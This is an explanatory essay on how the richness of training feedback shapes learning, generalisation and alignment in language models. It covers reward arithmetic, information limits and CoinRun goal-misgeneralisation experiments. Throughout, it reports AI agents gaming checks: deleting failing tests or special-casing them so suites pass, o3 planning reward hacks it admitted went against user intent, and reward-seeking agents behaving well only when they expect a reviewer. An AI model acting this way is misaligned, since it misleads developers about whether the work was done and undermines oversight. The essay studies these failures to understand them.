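# How the richness of training feedback affects generalisation and alignment

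## What the types of feedback are and how a model learns from them

Training feedback is information that a training algorithm uses to change a model. It describes the model's behaviour or the behaviour its developers want. A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions, solve problems and respect limits. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score is often a single number for the whole attempt, even if the attempt is long. Human teachers usually also correct, demonstrate and explain. Researchers are still working out whether richer feedback like this makes a model learn faster, whether what it learns carries over to new situations, and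 whether it ends up with the goals its trainers intended.

### One deleted test, six kinds of feedback

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to repair a program. The program has a suite of automatic tests, and one fails because a function mishandles leap years. The agent deletes that test. The suite now passes, but the function still mishandles leap years. Real agents do this. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file".

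If a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code, a program that runs the remaining tests will find that they pass and give the agent a 1. This is a scalar reward, which is feedback that consists of one number. It is also an outcome reward, because it grades only the final result, and it is sparse, because it comes once per attempt. The agent would also receive a 1 for repairing the code, so the reward does not distinguish the deletion from a repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting tests among the known forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and points out that training reinforces such behaviour just as it would a real solution. Many training environments therefore run hidden tests on the finished code. The agent would then receive a 0, but that score would not show that it had deleted a test.

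In a preference comparison, a reviewer compares the attempt with another, in which the agent repaired the function, and picks the better one. The result is a ranking of the two attempts. Its quality depends on what the reviewer looked at, because the agent may end both attempts with the same claim that all tests pass.

With a process reward, a grader marks each step. Reading the error message and finding the faulty function each get a high mark, and deleting the check gets a low one. This is dense feedback, which shows where the attempt went wrong but not what was wrong with that step.

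A demonstration is a worked example of the desired behaviour that the agent is trained to imitate. Here, it is a skilled programmer's repair from start to finish, which includes a full correct answer but nothing about deleting tests.

Written feedback is a criticism, correction or error message about a particular attempt, such as "You removed the leap-year test. Restore it, and correct the rule for century years." Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a critique can locate an error, identify a broken constraint or suggest a fix.

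An explanation adds the reason for the correction. Tests exist so that the next person who changes the code finds out when something breaks, and if a suite passes because a check is missing, the people who rely on it won't see the fault. This reason also applies to leaving the check in place but writing code that recognises it and returns the expected answer, which the correction doesn't cover. A developer can give such reasons before the model attempts a task, for instance in a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and sometimes why.

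### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its policy is its set of probabilities for the next token, given everything so far, and one complete attempt, from prompt to final output, is a rollout. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, adjust those probabilities after each batch of rollouts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces them to one expression:

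change in θ ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(token | context)

Here θ is the model's parameters and π is its policy. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely in that context. Ψ measures how good the choice of token was. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely, a negative Ψ makes it less likely, and a Ψ of zero has no effect.

The raw score makes a poor Ψ, because a score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard task and feeble on an easy one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular remedy, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt counts as good or bad relative to the others:

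advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the leap-year bug. Two repair the function, one deletes the test and five fail. The three that pass get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The algorithm applies the same +1.29 to every token of the two repairs and of the attempt that deletes the test, including both its sensible reading of the error message and its delete command.

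If the bug is hard and the deletion is the only one of the eight attempts that passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a rare success. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If each of *N* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, this happens with probability *p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a task that the model solves one time in a hundred, a group of eight attempts produces no update about 92% of the time.

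With process rewards, tokens in the same attempt can have different advantages. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised grades for its own step and all later ones. A low grade for the deletion therefore counts against the delete command and the steps before it, but not the steps after it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, can give tokens different advantages even from a single final score, because it trains a second network to estimate how well the attempt is going at each point.

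None of this depends on where the number comes from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, as the test suite does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons. In the standard recipe, as Lambert sets it out, the reward model gives each response a score *r* and models the probability that people prefer response A to response B as σ(*r*A − *r*B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 88%. Training the reward model raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's until the predictions fit the comparisons. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

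The reviewer's judgement about the deleted test therefore affects the agent only indirectly. It slightly changes the reward model, which then scores thousands of attempts that no reviewer has seen. Both the reward model and the agent have to generalise correctly, and the agent can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### How a demonstration changes a model

*DeepSeekMath* shows that one formula covers both imitation and reinforcement learning. The formula gives each token a weight, which depends on the reward in reinforcement learning and is 1 for every token of the demonstration in imitation. Training on the programmer's repair raises the probability of each token the programmer wrote, and lowers the probability of a delete command only because the probabilities at each position must add up to one.

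The types of feedback also differ in whose text the model trains on. Reinforcement learning is mostly on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own attempts, while imitation is usually off-policy, meaning that it trains on text from someone else. An agent that has only seen expert repairs has had no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Even when a model trains on its own answers, it matters how recent they are. *DeepSeekMath* trained one model on correct answers from its current version and another on correct answers from its starting version. The two performed similarly early in training, but the model trained on current answers later did better. Distillation resembles imitation but gives denser feedback, because the learner matches another model's probabilities for each token and not just the token that appeared.

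Neither formula has an obvious place for a sentence such as "you removed the leap-year test". Someone must first convert it into a number, a better attempt to imitate, or text that the model reads or learns to predict. Researchers have built training methods on each conversion. A correction that includes the repaired code is easy to convert. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a system for collecting varied feedback, can use such a correction to train the policy directly or turn it into a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred.

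### Three ways for feedback to be richer

"Richer" can mean that feedback arrives more often, that each piece contains more information, or that it gives reasons. Researchers and commentators often treat these as the same thing, but the deleted test shows how much they differ.

| Feedback | How often | What one piece contains | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail reward | Once per attempt | One of two values | None |
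| Preference comparison | Once per pair of attempts | Which attempt is better | None |
| Process reward | Once per step | One grade | None |
| Demonstration | A target for every token | A full solution | Only if the demonstrator writes them in |
| Written correction | Usually once per attempt | The fault, often with a fix | Sometimes |
| Explanation | Per attempt, or once in advance | The purpose of tests | Yes |

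Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that denser rewards, even a score at every step, help to work out which step mattered but don't explain what went wrong or how to fix it. Detailed feedback can also leave out the reason for a correction. An agent could follow the instruction "Restore line 40 and change the condition on line 12" perfectly without learning why it should leave the next test alone.

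*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions, including its granularity in time and whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe. None of the dimensions is for whether feedback includes reasons, and rules and principles count as description with or without a justification. Experiments also tend not to separate reasons from detail, since replacing a score with a written critique usually adds some of both. If the model then improves, the result does not show which of the two helped.

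### When a detailed judgement becomes one number

Feedback can also lose detail between the evaluator and the learner. For example, Metz, Lindner and colleagues describe a simple way to turn language into reward, in which a classifier scores a comment's tone as −1, 0 or +1. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) converted six types of simulated feedback into reward models. It treated a demonstration as a comparison in which the expert's behaviour is preferred to random behaviour, and a correction as a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original. Several of these reward models trained agents well, but the policy still received only numerical rewards.

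The most important example in current practice is the rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) combines the verdicts either with a weighted formula or by asking the judge for one overall score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the weights of the good properties that are present and the bad properties that are absent, then divides by the total weight.

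A rubric for the coding agent might assign a weight of 4 to a passing test suite, 2 to a repaired function and −4 to removing a test, with the last 4 points earned by leaving the tests alone. The attempt that deletes a test and passes the suite then earns 4 out of 10, as does an attempt that leaves the tests alone but repairs nothing. The judge recorded what each attempt did, but the learner receives 0.4 for both. Better weights would separate these two attempts but could give another pair the same score.

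A rubric's weights may not have the effect their designer intended. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that criteria with equal weights contribute unequally when the judge's scores are more decisive on some than on others. With one small judge model, the averaged score put a whole group of responses in the right order for 75% of groups in one dataset and 15% in another. Both figures fell when they used the true labels to rescale the criteria to equal influence. A rubric does make the score more accurate, because it directs the judge to things that a single overall impression might miss. But the agent can learn which criterion it failed only by correlating scores over many attempts.

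### Generalisation, alignment and the goal a model learns

A model generalises when it applies learned behaviour to situations that training did not contain. Situations unlike those in training are called out-of-distribution. A model is aligned to the extent that the goals its behaviour serves match those its developers or users intended. A model can generalise well and still be badly aligned, because its skills may carry over to new situations when its purpose does not.

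Shah, Varma and colleagues define this failure precisely in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). It occurs when a model in a new situation is still capable of the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. The definition doesn't require the model to have an inner desire, only that an observer can interpret its behaviour as solving a different task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an early example of an agent that avoids obstacles as skilfully as before but goes to the wrong place.

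The coding agent could fail in this way even if its feedback were always correct. Suppose its training environment locked the test files, so that only real repairs earned a 1. The agent may have learned to repair code, or it may have learned to make test suites pass by any available means, with repair being the only one available. Both policies score perfectly in training, but on a project with unlocked test files, an agent with the second policy deletes the test. If training had left the files unlocked and rewarded deletions, the same act would be reward hacking, and the remedy would be to correct the reward. With the locked files, the reward was already correct but didn't provide the information needed to tell the two goals apart.

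A more competent agent would still lack that information. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better understanding of the world can make matters worse if it lets a model plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. So even if rich feedback speeds up learning, that alone is not evidence that it improves alignment.

A model may also know what the trainer wants without being motivated by it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 whether one of its plans to cheat on a programming task fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 still planned a reward hack in most runs. Ignorance explains part of the behaviour, since o3 judged its hacks acceptable on some tasks, but it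 cannot explain the plan that o3 consistently said went against the user's intention.

Clearer instructions sometimes reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues built tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. When they replaced a loose prompt with one that told the model to stop and report faulty tests, GPT-5's cheating rate on short problems fell from 92% to 1%. On larger, more realistic repositories, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%. A prompt also doesn't change the model's parameters, so how the model behaves without it still depends on training.

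Training may make a model reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking agent would leave the tests alone if it expected a reviewer to read its changes, but would delete the tests if it expected only the pass rate to count. As long as it expects a careful reviewer, it behaves exactly like an agent that has adopted the purpose of testing as its own. This is the main problem with hoping that giving a model reasons will align it. A good explanation of why tests matter also describes very well what the grader is looking for, so either kind of agent can use it.

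### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can show how much a given signal could convey and whether two goals would earn identical rewards, but it cannot by itself predict which of those goals a real model will learn. Shah and colleagues note that this depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies and partly on chance.

Experiments with people can isolate what a reason adds to a correction when the learner certainly understands reasons. The results suggest hypotheses about models but do not confirm them, because a person who is told why tests matter interprets the reason using a lifetime of assumptions about what teachers want, and people do not learn by policy gradient.

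The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train copies of the same model on the same tasks and vary only the feedback. These experiments can show cause and effect if they change one dimension of richness at a time and test the models in situations where the intended goal and other goals they might have learned would lead to different actions. Without such situations, the tests measure a model's skill but not which goal it learned. Most of these experiments use models far smaller than the leading ones.

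Deployed systems show what happens at full scale, under pressures that no experimenter designed. Their developers change many parts of the training at once and publish few of the changes, so an incident can prove that a failure occurs but seldom shows which feedback caused it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cautions that, in experiments as well as in deployment, several goals can fit the behaviour that testers see, and that in practice it is often hard to tell whether a model has the wrong goal or lacks a skill.

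## Theory: how much information each type of feedback carries

Feedback can improve a model only if it carries information that the model's policy does not yet reflect. Information theory measures information in bits. A message with probability *q* carries −log₂(*q*) bits, so a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10. The number of bits limits how much a learner could learn from each type of feedback. Some researchers conclude that pass/fail rewards make learning slow and narrow, while others think a few bits are enough if they concern the right thing.

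### The right answer and the pass mark

Suppose a question has one right answer, and the model gives that answer with probability *p*. This is also its pass rate, the share of its attempts that succeed. If a trainer shows the model the right answer, the model receives −log₂(*p*) bits. If the trainer reveals only whether an attempt passed, the model receives −log₂(*p*) bits after a pass and −log₂(1 − *p*) bits after a fail. Weighting each result by how often it happens gives the average:

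H(*p*) = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This quantity, the entropy of the result, never exceeds 1 bit. The reinforcement learning (RL) essay *RL is more information inefficient than you thought* takes its title from the gap between the two quantities.

| Pass rate *p* | Bits from the right answer, −log₂(*p*) | Average bits from pass or fail, H(*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
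| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row describes an untrained model that picks one token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. Showing the model the right answer once gives it as much information as about 92,000 pass/fail results. Almost every attempt fails, and a failure rules out only one of the 100,000 candidates. A pass carries the full 16.6 bits because it identifies the answer.

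Pass/fail feedback can never carry more information on average than the right answer, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether the model's answer passes. The last row seems to show otherwise because its two figures measure different things. The 0.15 bits are what the model gains from seeing the right answer when its favourite is correct, while the 0.47 bits are an average over passing and failing. One time in ten the favourite is wrong, and the right answer then carries at least 3.3 bits. Its average is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3 = 0.47 bits. The two types of feedback are equal here only if there are just two possible answers, since ruling out one then identifies the other. With four equally likely answers, the right answer carries 2 bits and a pass/fail result carries 0.81 on average.

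### What a group of failures teaches

In practice, models learn less from hard tasks than the formula suggests, because the usual algorithms don't use all the information they receive. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail, which happens about 92% of the time (0.99⁸) on a problem that it solves one time in a hundred. Those failures carry about 0.12 bits of information, since they show that eight particular answers are wrong, but GRPO discards it. At a pass rate of 0.5, all eight attempts fail in fewer than 1% of groups.

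Developers can respond by choosing problems of the right difficulty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, keeps drawing prompts until every prompt in the batch has both passing and failing attempts, which let it reach the same performance faster. But *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no selection method can create a gradient on a problem that the model never solves. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed. This fits the theory, although weaker models would fail more often whatever made them weak.

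### Between a pass mark and a full solution

Most feedback falls between these extremes. Suppose a solution has five steps, with ten options for each step and only one correct sequence. A random attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, as in the first row above. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analysed problems of this form, with *L* steps and *k* options per step, in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. They measure difficulty as, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier attempts never determines how well the next will do. The second column below applies the entropy formula to a random first attempt, and the last two columns give their result and its rough size for this example.

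| Feedback on an attempt | Average bits from the first attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | 0.0002 | *k*^*L* | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | 0.5 | *k* × *L* | 50 |
| Position of that step and its correction | 3.7 | *L* | 5 |
| Full solution | 16.6 | Constant | 1 |

Even half a bit per attempt turns an exponential search into a short one, because the learner can settle the first step before moving on to the second. This is the best theoretical case for written feedback, but it depends on assumptions that real training may not meet. The learner must be able to interpret the feedback, the feedback must be unbiased, and the truth must be among the hypotheses the learner can consider. The theory also concerns a learner that uses feedback to adjust its next attempt without changing its parameters. And none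 of the four types of feedback gives reasons, although Xu and colleagues call the position of the first error an "explanation".

The same arithmetic applies to other types of feedback. A preference comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most 1 bit per pair. A judge who applies ten yes/no criteria could supply up to 10 bits, but if the training program adds the verdicts with equal weights, only eleven totals are possible and the maximum falls to 3.5 bits. *SFT v RL* (2025), a set of short proofs about a toy problem, shows that a yes/no reward on each of *T* tokens can carry up to *T* bits. A group of *K* attempts with one pass/fail reward each carries at most log₂(*K* + 1) bits about a single right answer. For eight attempts that is 3.2 bits rather than 8, because at most one of the different answers can be right.

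### How little information reaches a leading model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to leading models in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and every token gives it some information. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. The figure falls to about 11 once the model knows how common each token is, and to about 3 late in pretraining, when it can predict most of the text from context. Ord checked the 3-bit estimate against the rough size of GPT-4. About 10¹² parameters can hold some 3 × 10¹³ bits, and the model trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token.

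Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward gives at most 1 bit of information per attempt, and attempts are long. The first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed that an attempt needs about a million tokens. The model therefore receives less than 1 bit for every 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens it generates. At a million tokens per attempt, this is around a millionth of what pretraining supplies for the same computation.

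Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He also said that a graded score for partial success could carry more than 1 bit, though perhaps only a few more in practice, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded always matters for the task, but much of pretraining goes to details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

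That last caveat weakens the comparison more than it may appear to. In the toy problem of *SFT v RL*, a demonstration of a task the model already solves half the time carries 1 bit about how to solve it, however many tokens the demonstration contains. The remaining bits describe one way of writing out the solution. A pass/fail result at the same pass rate also carries up to 1 bit. So the gap in information about the task depends on how rare success is, not on how long the attempt is. Ord's ratio is a good guide to how much text a model could absorb, but not to how quickly it could get better at a task it can already sometimes do.

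Ord later linked low information to poor returns on computation. *How Well Does RL Scale* estimates that reinforcement learning needs about a million times more computation to match the gain between two generations of GPT models, where pretraining needed about a hundred times more. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on such scaling is thin. The reasoning also has a gap, because a fixed shortage of bits would multiply the computation needed for every gain by the same factor but would not make each further gain require more than the last. Attempts that grow longer during training could explain part of this increase, since each bit is then spread over more tokens.

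### One bit per attempt and the size of the update

John Schulman argued in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that if reinforcement learning transmits so little information, a small part of the model should be able to store all of it. The study is about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices whose size depends on a number called the rank.

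The policy-gradient formula multiplies a direction by a score. The direction depends on the model and the attempt it has just made, and only the score depends on the grader's unknown rule. All the information in the update about that rule therefore comes from the score, and a score with *B* possible levels carries at most log₂(*B*) bits. This limit holds for a model of any size, even though the update changes every parameter, because the same score scales every change.

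Schulman's team trained a Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the model received at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for that model, with a rank of 1, has 3 million parameters. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this LoRA could store about 6 million bits. As predicted, training it worked as well as training the whole model. Schulman limited the claim to policy-gradient methods that use one reward at the end of each attempt. An algorithm that also learned to predict what happens during an attempt could get far more information from each one.

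Two small independent tests give mixed support. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* trained a simple network to memorise a random number. When the network was shown the number, it needed two episodes regardless of how many numbers were possible. With a pass/fail reward it needed 19 episodes for 10 possibilities, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500, which is close to the predicted one-for-one growth. A third version rewarded guesses for being close, which carries more information, but the network took 7,004 episodes with 10 possibilities and never finished with 100 or more, apparently because it got stuck on guesses that earned partial credit. A similar experiment with a language model failed, as only 3 of 120 runs converged. Memorising a random number is also the least favourable case for a pass/fail reward, since nothing the network has already learned can help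 it guess.

Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, tested whether a reward for every step or token requires a higher LoRA rank than a single reward at the end, as it should if the number of bits in the feedback determines how much storage training needs. In 54 runs with a small Qwen model, a LoRA of rank 1 matched full training under all three rewards, and the single final reward produced a larger final gain than distillation, the densest signal. Gernitis concluded that training was slightly adjusting a skill the model already had. However, each run had only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so even the densest signal may have carried too little information to fill the smallest LoRA. The 100 test questions were also too few to detect moderate differences between ranks.

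### A few bits about the right thing

Reinforcement learning on language models is often fast, which is a problem for the argument that it should be slow. In Gernitis's runs, the final pass/fail reward raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 37.5% to about 52% within 100 training steps. Those steps supplied at most 1,600 bits (200 bytes) of information.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues offer an explanation in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). A model imitating a demonstration cannot tell which features of the text made the solution work, so it must learn the phrasing and layout along with the method. A reward identifies the features that matter, because over many attempts they rise and fall with the reward, while everything else varies at random and cancels out. The reward supplies few bits, but all of them concern success at the task. A model that is already close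 to succeeding needs only a small change in the right direction.

Their experiment limited how much a model could change by training only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on school-level word problems from 76% to 91%, while imitation raised it to 83%. With 120 trained parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%. Part of the gain may have come from learning how to present answers, since the untrained model scored 88% under a different set-up in the same paper. But this is unlikely to explain all of it, because training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40% to 50%, and training the whole model reached only 55%.

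Reinforcement learning also tends to beat training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token. *SFT v RL* shows why this is not strong evidence against counting bits. Although the imitated tokens seem to give the model far more information, they provide no more than a bit or so about the task per attempt, because the successes have to be found by generating attempts and checking them. Imitating only the successes also ignores the failures, which discards half of the available bit at a pass rate of 0.5.

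A harder test is to assign rewards at random, so that they carry zero bits about which answers are right, and see whether the improvement disappears. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, reports that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the improvement in that experiment therefore cannot be due to the few bits of information that correct rewards carry.

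Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. The way the training algorithm limits the size of its updates may favour behaviours the model already has, such as code-style reasoning. The model may also have seen the benchmark in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and the gains largely vanished on a newer competition. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes a more general explanation, that random updates can make a skill easier to use if the starting model can already produce it in response to the prompt.

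These results matter because Gernitis used Qwen models, as did Morris and colleagues. Their experiments show that a very small change can produce a large improvement, but not how much of that improvement came from information in the reward. Schulman's team chose a Llama model for its main tests to avoid this problem, and the results agree with the claim that little storage is enough.

The two positions are compatible because the amount of information in pass/fail feedback depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it almost never succeeds, each result carries almost no information, however relevant that information is, so pass/fail feedback could not teach a model English from scratch. If pretraining has already raised the pass rate to between a few per cent and 50 per cent, each result carries a useful fraction of a bit about exactly what the trainer is scoring.

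### Narrow information or narrow tasks

Ord explained the success of reinforcement learning differently, hypothesising that the shortage of bits limits the range of a model's abilities but not how good it can become at any one of them. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better than humans in one area, as it did with the board game Go, but it does little for areas left out of training. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, yet training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of topics that nobody had chosen, and each new model surprised its developers with abilities they had not planned. Ord expected such surprises to become rarer as reinforcement learning takes up more of training.

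The narrowness could instead come from the range of tasks in training. Predicting the next token of any text on the internet amounts to practising an enormous number of tasks at once, while a reward for correct mathematics covers only mathematics. On this view, what a model learns from a task transfers no further in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, but pretraining includes more tasks. The Atari agents are weak evidence either way, because they began with no knowledge, whereas a language model begins with a great deal of knowledge that different tasks can share.

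Both explanations predict uneven abilities, but they imply different remedies. If the cause is a shortage of information, more informative feedback on the same tasks should help a model on tasks outside its training. If the cause is a narrow range of tasks, pass/fail feedback on a wider range should have that effect, and richer feedback on the old tasks would mostly help the model learn those tasks faster.

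Training with sparse rewards can improve a model on tasks it was not trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a specialist model in each of four areas and tested it on the other three. In nine of the twelve combinations, the specialist scored higher than the original model, by as much as 25.9 points. However, the specialist in database queries got 4 points worse at mathematics. The rewards had only two or three levels in every area, so the amount of information per attempt cannot explain why some skills carried over and others did not.

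*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts separately from the source of the reward. For mathematics and code, neither choice made much difference. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with an answer checker. Open-ended tasks such as chat improved most with open-ended prompts and a reward model, while an answer checker soon stopped helping, whatever the prompts. Every version gave the model one number per attempt, so how broadly the model improved depended heavily on what that number measured. This favours the explanation based on tasks, but it isn't a clean test, because a reward model's graded score can carry more bits than a pass-or-fail result.

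There is also some evidence that more informative rewards help when the tasks stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a very small model to answer questions with a search tool. One reward required an exact match with the right answer, and two others gave partial credit. Across seven benchmarks, six of which were not used in training, the exact-match reward did worst in every repetition, even when the researchers scored the answers by exact match. Partial credit makes it less likely that a whole group of attempts receives the same score, which would explain the result, but the experiment did not establish that this was the cause. It covered one model, one training dataset and three repetitions.

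The link between low-information feedback and narrow learning is plausible but unproven, and the range of tasks and rewards seems to matter at least as much. The theory alone could not have settled the question, because two models could receive the same amount of information and generalise quite differently. A reward determines whether an update encourages or discourages an attempt, and how strongly, but how the parameters change to achieve this, and how that change affects other tasks, depends on the model.

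### What a count of bits cannot tell

The bits in Schulman's proof describe the grader's rule, including any mistakes in it. If a test suite accepts code after an agent has deleted a failing test, the resulting reward of 1 is accurate information about what the suite accepts but misleading about what the developer wanted. With more bits from the same suite, the agent would learn the wrong rule more efficiently.

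A pass also doesn't show why the attempt passed. GRPO gives a rare pass an especially large weight, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a lucky guess gets the same weight as sound reasoning. The rarest passes carry the most information by the formula at the start of this section, but they are also the most likely to result from luck or cheating.

Even a perfect grader can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. When the coding agent trains with locked test files, repairing code and making tests pass by any available means earn the same rewards. Results that are equally likely under both goals carry zero bits about which one the agent has learned, no matter how many there are. If the two goals start out equally likely, one bit is enough to separate them, but it has to come from a case where they lead to different actions. A demonstration of a repair can run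 to thousands of tokens without including such a case. The four-word instruction "never remove a test" covers one, though an agent may follow it only to satisfy its grader.

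## Theory: why the same reward fits many different goals

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known case of a correct reward producing the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent earns a fixed reward for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, and agents trained on enough of them play almost perfectly. Those tests could not show whether the agents had learned to seek the coin or to reach the right-hand end of the level, because the two were always in the same place.

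Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end, even though the reward was correct throughout.

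In a later test of the same kind, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and the agent then got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time. This is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because an agent running right often bumps into it by accident. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain the difference.

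Both "go right" and "go to the end wall" fitted the training rewards. To see which goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. But the second network in PPO, which estimates how well an attempt is going, had learned something different. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. This network gives the agent a denser signal than the reward does, but it learned that signal from the same ambiguous rewards, so it could not correct the agent's goal.

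An observer also needs to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Langosco and colleagues compared the explanation that an agent was pursuing some goal with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised its moves and got stuck when started from a new position had a probability of 0.07. The calculation needs a list of every goal the agent might have, which soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

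### Moving the coin in a few levels

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, but placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level.

These experiments changed only the training situations. The feedback was as sparse as before, a single number for getting the coin. Varied data is therefore an alternative to richer feedback, and any experiment meant to show that an explanation improved a model's goals should check whether a few well-chosen training cases would have done the same.

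The variety has to be the right kind, however. CoinRun's levels already differed widely in layout and difficulty, and the agents learned to handle new levels but not what to look for in them. The researchers could add the right kind of variety because they knew which coincidence to break. They also found a harder case, a maze where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around that corner, the agent still used the location as a guide, and it stopped only when the region was quite large. So an agent can keep a wrong goal even after that goal has begun to reduce its reward somewhat.

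In another maze the agent learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice is consistent with the training rewards, which had never distinguished colour from shape.

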